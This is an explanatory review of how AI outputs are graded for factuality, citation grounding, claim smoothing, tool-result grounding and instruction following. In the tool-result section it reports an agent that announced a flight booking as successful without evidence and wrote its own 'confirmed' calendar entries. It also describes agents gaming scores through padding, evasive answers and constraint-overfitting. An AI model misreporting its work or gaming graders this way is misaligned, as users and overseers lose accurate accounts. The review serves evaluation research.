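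Developers still use this kind of grading. *Thomson* reports the F-score on SimpleQA Verified, and *Cortex* (2026) applies the three grades to the original SimpleQA. The *Cortex* prompt has the grader mark a reply incorrect if it adds a false claim, whereas Haas and colleagues tell the grader to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. Scores under the two sets of rules aren't comparable. A grader with only the reference answer also can't easily detect whether an added claim is false.

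Questions can also be too obscure to represent what people ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a later set of questions that reflect many users' interests and have stable answers, all of which appear in Wikipedia.

All these tests measure what a model remembers, which poorly predicts what an agent will get right when it can search. Haas and colleagues report a top F-score of 55.6 in September 2025 for models without tools, and nearly perfect results for models with them. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether a model that is accurate in short answers will be accurate in long ones. A briefing contains many claims, with no reference answer for any of them.

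### From a page of text to a list of verdicts

Suppose the briefing includes the sentence "Its operating profit fell to €38 million as freight costs rose, which is a worrying sign." Most systems for checking long texts would handle it in roughly these steps.

1. **Split the text into claims.** This sentence contains at least four: the profit was €38 million, it fell, freight costs rose, and this is a worrying sign. A careful splitter would add a fifth, that the higher costs caused the fall.
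2. **Make each claim readable alone.** "Its operating profit" becomes the operating profit of a named company in a named quarter.
3. **Drop what nobody can check.** "This is a worrying sign" is an opinion.
4. **Search for evidence** on each remaining claim.
5. **Give a verdict** on whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves the matter open.
6. **Compute a score** from the verdicts.

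Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the approach in *FActScore*, using only some of these steps. They asked models to write short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They split the text into individual facts because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The score is the share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model agreed to write.

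Human checkers gave ChatGPT a score of 58%, the older InstructGPT 42% and the search engine Perplexity 71%. These results are now dated. Automation was attractive because the biographies contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, and each biography cost $4 to check.

The automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether each fact is true. The paper reports an error rate below 2%, meaning the difference between the automatic and human averages for a whole set of biographies, using whichever variant worked best for the model that wrote them. Wrong verdicts on single facts can cancel out in these averages. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama-based grader did, but its errors were mostly unsupported facts that it passed, so its averages were often further from the human ones. A grader that ranks models well may therefore be a bad choice for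 finding the false sentence in a particular briefing.

Retrieval brought ChatGPT's score much closer to the human one. When ChatGPT judged the factual accuracy of InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it gave them 82%, while human raters gave them 42%. With Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT gave them 48%.

Newer models recall facts better, but there is still reason not to rely on their memory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on false pairings of songs and chart positions. Both rejected near misses less often than random errors. A grader needs to catch near misses, since an agent that should write €38 million is more likely to write €48 million than €2 billion.

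*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which small models had to detect hallucinated answers in Arabic without searching. It defines a hallucination as a fabricated, unsupported or incorrect claim presented as true. The best system scored 0.77 on new questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rules limited entries to 13 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

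### What the later systems changed

SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also added steps to rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone and to discard irrelevant facts. By default, it makes five searches per fact.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) independently compares SAFE and FActScore. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. Part of this gap arises because FActScore checks whether a Wikipedia page supports the fact, while the people could look anywhere.

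SAFE's advantage required much more time and money. Without running steps in parallel, it took almost 29 minutes and $0.49 per response, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore. Zhao and colleagues reported these figures when comparing these systems with their own, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and makes a single Google search only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. BAFE's verdicts matched people's on 89.3% of the facts, and it cost $0.07 per response. SAFE's repeated queries often returned the same results or distracting ones, so more searching doesn't necessarily help.

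Biographies are unusually easy to split into claims and check. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed for texts that mix facts with advice, opinions and examples. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, so they would treat "I am 1000% better" as a claim to verify, and a text could lose points for containing it. VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state that can be checked against evidence. It reads each sentence along with a few neighbouring ones, so it can replace pronouns during extraction instead of in a separate rewriting step.

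Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were looking for the list with fewer uncheckable claims, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To test the verdicts, people labelled 320 claims using the search results. A small Llama model that Song and colleagues trained to give verdicts reached an F1 of 0.84 against those labels. Running the pipeline on commercial models instead cost $1,038 for 400 responses, or about $2.60 each.

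VeriScore was still slow. For a typical response of 14 sentences containing 23 claims, it made 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to verify them. VeriFastScore (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) extracts and verifies the claims in one model call. It uses each sentence verbatim as a search query, puts all the results into one long prompt, and has a small trained model list the claims with a verdict on each.

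The paper reports that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, although their average times, 23 and 104 seconds, suggest a factor of about 4.5. The two systems' scores for individual responses have a correlation of 0.80. This doesn't measure agreement with people, and VeriFastScore learned from VeriScore's verdicts, so it may have learned VeriScore's mistakes. One of the researchers read 401 of VeriFastScore's claims and found none that were invented, but the system had missed claims in 29% of the responses.

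| System | Where it looks | Check of its verdicts | Cost or time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 70.0% agreement with people | $0.02, 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per claim | 84.5% agreement with people | $0.49, 29 minutes |
| VeriScore | Google, one search per claim | F1 of 0.84 against human labels | about $2.60 with commercial models; 104 seconds with small trained ones |
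| VeriFastScore | Google, one search per sentence | correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore | 23 seconds |

Only the FActScore and SAFE rows come from the same test. The costs also depend on the length of the responses and on the models and prices at the time.

### Precision, recall and padding

FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model can get a high score by writing very little. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England gets every fact right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

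SAFE therefore introduced a second measure, F1 at K, which VeriScore also uses. K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full marks on recall. If a response makes C claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / C

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If S, the number of supported claims, is zero, the score is also zero. Suppose K is 15, and a grader extracts 12 claims from the board briefing and finds support for 9. Precision is 9/12 = 0.75 and recall is 9/15 = 0.60. F1 at K is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

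This recall only counts supported claims, not whether the briefing includes the facts the board needs, so a briefing that omits the profit warning can still score 1 if it has 15 other supported claims. Recall also depends heavily on K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they compared, and this median ranged from 11 to 32 depending on the type of question. If the other agents wrote shorter briefings and K fell to 9, the same briefing would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86.

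Even the definition of recall varies. VeriFastScore divides the total number of claims, including unsupported ones, by K. The briefing's recall would then be 12/15 = 0.80 and its F1 about 0.77, and its three unsupported claims would help raise the score.

Response length affects precision and F1 at K in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Their experiments suggest that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less certain details. A developer who compares two agents on precision alone will tend to favour the one that writes less. F1 at K favours longer responses until they reach K supported claims, a preference that Song and colleagues acknowledge is debatable.

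Both measures also count every claim equally, and this makes them easy to inflate. Say that one of the nine supported claims is "The finance director presented the results to investors on 4 May". A splitter could turn it into six:

- The company has a finance director.
- The company has results.
- The finance director gave a presentation.
- The presentation was about the results.
- The presentation was to investors.
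- The presentation was on 4 May.

The briefing now has 17 claims, of which 14 are supported. Its precision rises from 0.75 to 0.82, and its F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.88 with K still at 15. The briefing's text hasn't changed, and the same three claims remain unsupported. If the splitter divides every agent's work this way, K will also rise and cancel part of the gain in F1, but precision will still be too high.

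Tools that split text into claims can produce trivial or redundant ones. Raters in Song and colleagues' study found that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and turned a single statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place".

An agent could also exploit the problem by padding its own output. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Its remedy is to keep only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied this filter to ordinary biographies from 12 models. It removed nearly half of the claims, but the average FActScore only fell from 33.0% to 32.3%. The filter seems useful mainly as protection against padding, since it changes scores little where there is none.

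### Lost context and bad splits

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties of a good claim. It should be impossible to split further, keep the meaning of the original, be worth checking, and make sense without the surrounding text. Models of that period produced such claims poorly in Chinese. Without special training, the best model scored 44% on an F1 measure of how closely its claims matched those written by people.

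It is hard to have all four properties at once. "He was a director" can't be split further, but no one can check it without knowing who "he" is. A system can fill in the context, but adding too much changes the claim. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, the rewritten claim might be "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which a grader would rightly reject because of the date, even though the original claim is true.

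How a text is split into claims, and whether context is added to them, has a large effect on scores. On the same set of biographies, Wanner and colleagues got an average FActScore of 33% when they only split the text, 46% when they split it and then added context, and 48% when they did both at once. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) also found that different splitters produce different scores for the same text, and warns that a higher score doesn't mean a better splitter. Two published scores are comparable only if the same pipeline produced both.

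Wanner and colleagues' solution is to give the grader both the short claim to judge and the longer version for context. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help with errors that arise only when claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every fact for one Dick Hanley or the other, so the paragraph scores 100% even though no such person exists. A briefing that attributes one subsidiary's results to another with a similar name could pass in the same way.

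Some sentences shouldn't be split into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A grader can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. The briefing's claim that freight costs caused the fall in profit has the same structure, and the cause is probably what the board most wants to know.

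*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that graders checking a complex claim whole tend to mark it as supported when the evidence covers only some of its parts. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved results when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. With general evidence or noisy verdicts, splitting made no difference or made results worse.

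*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when necessary. It first maps which of the people, things and dates in the sentence are linked. If the links form a single compact network, the grader judges the whole sentence. If they form a long chain or several separate groups, the grader judges each link while still seeing the full sentence, and searches again only for the parts that remain undecided. The paper reports better verification with all five models it tested as graders.

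Models that split a text into claims rarely misstate it, at least on simple material. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted, mostly from factual texts similar to FActScore's biographies. One claim misrepresented its source, and 13 needed more context to be understood. On such material, the size of the claims and the evidence available for each are likely to be bigger problems.

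### Missing and misleading evidence

Most systems that search the web read only the snippets on the results page, which often omit the passage needed to check a claim. When people labelled search results for VeriScore, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth did so 13.3% of the time. In one case, the snippets didn't settle whether Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because none mentioned both the tigers and the era. A grader would have had to find and read longer documents, or know the subject.

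"Unsupported" usually means that the search was inconclusive. Of the 320 claims that people labelled for VeriScore, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore combines the last two groups into "unsupported", as do many systems that need a simple pass or fail. A developer who treats the share of unsupported claims as the share of false ones could badly overestimate the errors, and would do better to keep the groups separate and send undecided claims to a person.

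Checks against public sources are most likely to wrongly reject claims that are true but obscure. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly says who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because it checks only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, and the director's name is on the film's page. Min and colleagues found a similar mistake in their human labels, where a checker rejected a claim about a man's job at a newspaper because only the newspaper's page mentioned it. Web search helps in cases like these, but not with facts that no public page contains, so an accurate briefing based on a company's internal accounts could still get a very low score.

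The open record can also support a false claim. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that credited a film with several awards in one place and a single award in another, and cited a news story that didn't support the larger number. Wei and colleagues found reputable websites that gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Rajendhran and colleagues report that a search can return passages on both sides of a claim, which can reverse the verdict.

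For this reason, Min and colleagues define their score relative to a chosen source rather than as a measure of truth. The choice of source matters a great deal for the briefing with the misprinted profit. If other sites have copied the news article, a search will return several pages with the €48 million figure, and the grader will mark the claim as supported. Requiring support from two websites, as SimpleQA did for its reference answers, wouldn't catch the error, because the copies are on different websites. To catch it, the grader would have to give more weight to the company's accounts than to any number of articles about them.

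## Checking claims against the sources the agent cites or was given

A grader can check a claim by opening the cited source first, as a director who doubts a figure in the briefing probably would. This is often easier than searching the web because the agent has already said where to look. But it only tests groundedness, meaning whether the source supports the claim, and not whether the claim is true. The briefing that repeats its source's misprinted €48 million would pass, while one that correctly says €38 million but links to a page about the company's directors would fail.

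A developer will usually want to test both whether the cited sources support a claim and whether the claim is true. The grading prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, calls for a separate verdict on each, and the grader may use all the available evidence for the second. The agent needs a better link when a claim is true but its citation doesn't support it, and a better source when the claim matches its source but is false. The second problem is a real risk, since *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading documents lead research agents to false conclusions.

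### Does the source exist, and does it say this?

A citation grader must check whether the source exists as the agent describes it and whether it supports the agent's claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) calls these checks reference grounding and content grounding. One of its examples cites the correct paper for SimpleQA but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", the opposite of what the paper requires. A grader that only confirmed the paper's title would have passed this claim.

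A source may also support only part of a claim. In an example from *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, the claim is that something launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, but the source gives only the launch date. *CompareDR* has a separate label for such cases, while HalluHard counts them as failures.

Some claims need more than one source. Checking "Operating profit fell to €38 million" may require this year's accounts for the figure and last year's for the fall, so a grader that reads one page at a time could wrongly reject it. With the *Dr.Credit* prompt, the grader therefore judges several cited pages together as well as individually.

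### HalluHard

HalluHard, released in February 2026, has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The tested model answers a seed question and then two follow-ups from a second model playing the user. It must cite sources for its factual claims throughout. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, whose details a model is unlikely to have memorized.

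Outside programming, the grader works in four steps.

1. A model extracts claims that have a citation, together with the citation.
2. A model searches the web for the source, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. A program downloads web pages and PDFs in full and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini gives a verdict on the reference and on the content. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own searches takes over.

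Reading the full text of a cited source can change a grader's verdict. SAFE rejected a claim about particle decays because its search snippets didn't mention the specific point, though they showed that the cited review covered the general topic. HalluHard's grader found the point in the review itself. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for those HalluHard's grader checks the whole response for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist.

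A claim counts as hallucinated if either its reference or its content fails the check. The strongest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, averaged a 30.2% hallucination rate across the four fields, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search had a rate of 38.2%. All the models in the study date from August to December 2025, so these rates don't describe current models.

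On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately.

| | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search fixes most of the references but leaves many claims that the sources don't support. The grader automatically fails the content of any claim whose reference fails, so the second column includes most of the failures in the first. Among claims with a sound reference, roughly 24% of Opus's and 48% of GPT-5.2's went beyond their source with search on.

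Part of that gap may come from the choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link. A model can therefore lower its rate by citing sources that are easier to read, even if they are worse.

The 30% also isn't the share of claims that are false. The reference check is so strict that the grader once rejected a real physics article because the citation ended at page 644 and the publisher's record at 645. But the grader doesn't score claims without a citation, so an agent isn't penalized for inventing a fact if it cites nothing for it. The grader also doesn't count pages that return an error as hallucinations.

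Two postgraduate students checked the grader by judging more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions, which took about ten hours. The table shows the students' agreement with each other and each automatic grader's agreement with their consensus.

| | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
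| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, HalluHard's grader and SAFE differ by about seven claims, all from the same ten responses. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show which grader is better. In a second check, one person reviewed the grader's verdicts on 100 legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. Seeing the verdicts first may have made the reviewer more likely to agree.

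Most content errors concerned how literally a source must match the claim, which was also the students' main disagreement. The grader rejected a summary of a psychology book because the summary's sample classroom questions weren't in the book. For a trademark case, it accepted a general rule about puns that the human reviewer couldn't find in the court's opinion.

### When the user supplies the document

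Sometimes the user attaches a document, such as a set of accounts, and tells the agent to use nothing else. The grader then doesn't need to search, because the whole document fits in its prompt. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's test of how well models answer from a supplied document alone. The test has 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) in fields such as finance, medicine and law.

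The instructions forbid outside knowledge, so a true statement from the model's memory can still fail. Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure instruction following, since the model must keep to the document when told to. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how readily a model makes things up. But a board that wants only a summary of its audited accounts probably cares both that the model makes nothing up and that it keeps to the document.

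One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being grounded, a response with 5 claims would pass 90% of the time and one with 20 claims only 67% of the time. As with FActScore, the safest strategy would be to say very little. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". Any report of a fall in revenue supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't explain why revenue fell.

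The graders therefore also judge whether a response addresses the request, and a response that all three judge evasive counts as inaccurate. This rule reduced scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It catches only the worst cases, as Jacovi and colleagues intended. On a labelled set of 450 responses, the individual graders missed between 63% and 81% of the evasive ones, so a unanimous vote would have caught at most about 19%.

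An agent can also easily avoid errors by answering "The document doesn't say." The grader in *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that combine tools and documents, accepts this answer only if the information is missing.

The grader's prompt can greatly change how many ungrounded responses it catches, and raw accuracy may not show the improvement. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on about 400 responses with human labels, 87% of which were grounded. When GPT-4o gave a single verdict on the whole response, it caught only 6% of the ungrounded ones. When it had to label every sentence and quote the supporting passage, it caught 68%. Its raw accuracy still fell from 85% to 81%, because it also rejected 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%.

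The three graders were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final score is the average of their scores. The main reason for using several was that models scored their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. The graders also differed in how strict they were. On the public half of the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 91% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses and GPT-4o passed 82%. Averaging reduces the effect of one grader's bias towards its own outputs, but it can't remove mistakes that all the graders make.

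*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a suite Google released in December 2025, keeps the same requests but uses two newer graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table below shows how they performed on 320 responses with human ratings. The middle column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses failed | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
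| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 68% | 72% |
| Passing everything | 100% | 0% | 79% |

Their balanced accuracies are about 66% and 70%, which is modest for graders given the whole source. If these rates held for every model, a model would score about 78% if all its responses were grounded and about 42% if none were. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. The worst, o4-mini, scored 29.3%, which is below 42%, so the rates clearly vary with the model being graded, although disqualified answers may explain some of the shortfall. Small differences on this leaderboard are therefore hard to interpret.

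The suite also shows that a model can be more accurate than another but less grounded. Gemini 3 Pro answered 84% of the search questions correctly and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on grounding, 74.2% to 69.0%.

A grader may do better if it is shown hallucinations that people have already labelled. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, reports that this substantially improves automatic grading of answers based on supplied documents.

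### Claims that have no citation of their own

Long reports rarely repeat a citation after every sentence, so a grader that skips uncited claims will miss many that have a source. To find the sources of such claims, the grader in *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation, while types B and C depend on a cited sentence earlier in the same paragraph or in a previous one. Types D to F are structural remarks, the report's own material and claims with no recoverable source. The grader checks only types A to C.

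For a sentence s that depends on earlier sentences r₁, r₂ and so on, the sources to check are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of sources that s itself cites. In one example, a report says that certain solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories, and cites a source. The next sentence credits layers of different semiconductors, and the next paragraph says that the gain will reduce the land needed for solar farms. Both inherit the source. The report then says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier supports this, so it is type F.

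A wrong link can make a sound claim fail, but it can't by itself make an unsupported claim pass, because the grader still has to find support in the inherited source. The hurricane claim never gets a verdict, even though it is the one a reader would most want checked. To check it, a grader would have to search public sources for evidence instead.

Han and colleagues tested the stages against expert annotations, using GPT-5-mini. The model extracted 91% of the claims that experts had marked, and scored an F1 of 79 out of 100 at separating claims it should verify from the rest. It was better at checking claims than at choosing which ones to check, and its verdicts had an F1 of 92 when it saw the full sources and 87 when it saw only selected passages. Using selected passages cut the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per thousand claims.

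Errors in a report can also arise before the writing stage. Some research agents use one model to plan, several to write research notes and another to combine the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare the final report with the plan and notes rather than with the original web pages. This helps developers find out whether the writing model distorted an accurate note or repeated an error that was already in the notes.

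### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A report can mislead even when a source supports every sentence. Suppose two of the briefing's sources attribute the fall in margins to freight costs, while a third says this is true only in Europe and discounts did more damage elsewhere. The sentence "Higher freight costs caused the fall in margins" would have two good citations, but it would omit the effect of discounts outside Europe, which the board needs to know about.

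*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines a smoothed claim as one that draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, has some support, and is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. The paper's grader, SmoothScore, extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, two agents search all the cited documents, one for support and the other for limits, conditions and contradictions. The system groups the evidence by topic so that a judge can compare related evidence. The judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means material smoothing and 4 or more means severe smoothing.

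The October 2026 study tested seven systems, including newer models than HalluHard's, on four benchmarks. These are the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four.

| System | Material or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
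| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Two people independently scored 73 of the claims. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time. However, this person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored that high. Many of the flags are therefore debatable, though that probably can't explain a gap as large as that between 27% and 93%.

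Gemini also cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models, which gave the sceptical agent more chances to find an objection. But within each system, reports that cited more documents scored almost the same as those that cited fewer.

A more likely cause is that the agents hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench and otherwise worked from search snippets, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of claims with material or severe smoothing.

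| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Instructions added | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents supplied | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Neither change was enough alone. An agent can't report a qualification it hasn't read, and it may leave out one it has read unless someone tells it to be careful.

SmoothScore checks only the documents the report cites, so an agent that ignores a dissenting source appears better calibrated than one that cites the source and plays it down. To catch this, a grader would have to search for evidence the agent left out.

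### Statements about what a tool returned

When an agent tells a customer that it has updated their address, the evidence is in the transcript's tool results rather than on a web page. Code can do part of the checking. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, requires every identifier, quoted phrase and quantity in the final answer to appear somewhere in the tool results. If the answer contains a phrase such as "updated successfully", the agent must also have called a tool whose name suggests that it changes data.

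Checking that the details in an answer appear in the tool results takes little compute and catches crude inventions, but the matching text may concern a different customer, and an update that the agent reports may have failed. The check would also reject correct arithmetic, such as a profit of €38 million calculated from revenue of €200 million and costs of €162 million, if the profit figure itself appears nowhere in the results. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research and writes it up, handles numbers more flexibly. The writing model has to tag each claim with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log, and the checker allows for rounding and for differences between percentages and fractions. For citations, however, a grader model is given only the abstract of the cited work, so it can't confirm details that appear only in the full text.

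Grader models can check an agent's claims against its sources even when the agent paraphrases them. The grading prompt in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compares an agent's factual claims with the tool results it received, whether or not those results were true. An honest report of a tool error counts as grounded, but detailed claims from an agent that called no tools probably don't. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) likewise tells its grader not to penalise an agent for faults in the tool's data. This is a fair way to grade the agent, but the customer may still get a wrong answer, so developers need to test the tools separately.

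The opposite case is a correct answer without evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate graphical interfaces, calls this an "ungrounded pass" to distinguish it from a success that the recorded evidence supports. The agent may have guessed or remembered the answer from training, and might not succeed again.

Graders also need to consider where a tool result came from. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights clicked through the site without taking the page snapshots that would have shown whether the booking had succeeded. It announced success anyway and created two calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". A grader that searched the transcript for evidence of the booking could find it in those calendar entries, even though the agent had written them itself.

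These checks all require the transcript, which outsiders often can't get. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

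## Grading whether instructions were followed

A grader often needs only the instructions and the output to judge whether the instructions were followed. The operator's instructions are usually in a system prompt, a standing message that the agent receives before anything from the user.

Code can check a word limit, a file format or a required phrase, but a person or a grader model has to judge tone, suitability for an audience and whether the output follows a rule such as "no investment advice". Some requirements need both kinds of check. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the instructions of 50 real agents, gives the example of an abstract that must have at least 100 words. A model finds the abstract, and code counts the words.

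### Requirements that code can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more instructions that a short program can verify. There are 25 types of instruction, including a maximum number of words, no commas, and output entirely in JSON (a standard data format).

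Strict scoring runs the program on the unedited reply, which can fail for something trivial. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text break the exact match. Loose scoring also checks copies of the reply with the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") or the last line (often "Hope it helps.") removed, in every combination. Counting the original, that makes eight versions, and the reply passes if any of them passes.

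Loose scoring can wrongly pass a response. A 320-word briefing with a 25-word opening line would pass a 300-word limit, because one of the eight versions omits that line and has only 295 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. The choice made little difference for GPT-4, which followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

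Neither version checks the quality of the reply. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. A short reply meets that limit even if it names the wrong person. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, partly addresses this by giving zero to any reply that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows.

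By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow instructions in general or only IFEval's 25 types. IFBench has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, attached to previously unpublished requests from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. That is probably right, but they also chose the new types to be challenging, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

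They then trained models using code checks like these as the reward. One small model, Tülu 3, improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a grader model compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task. For example, a model told to write a tiramisu recipe without using any word twice will avoid repeating words even if the recipe suffers. A developer who selects agents on code checks alone could end up with one that always stays within a 300-word limit but writes worse briefings.

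### Turning an instruction into questions

For requirements that code can't check, most recent tests split the instruction into yes/no questions. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether every review is one sentence long, and whether the summary captures the reviews' main points.

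The score is the share of all requirements that the model met:

score = requirements met, over all instructions / total requirements, over all instructions

An instruction with eight questions therefore counts four times as much as one with two.

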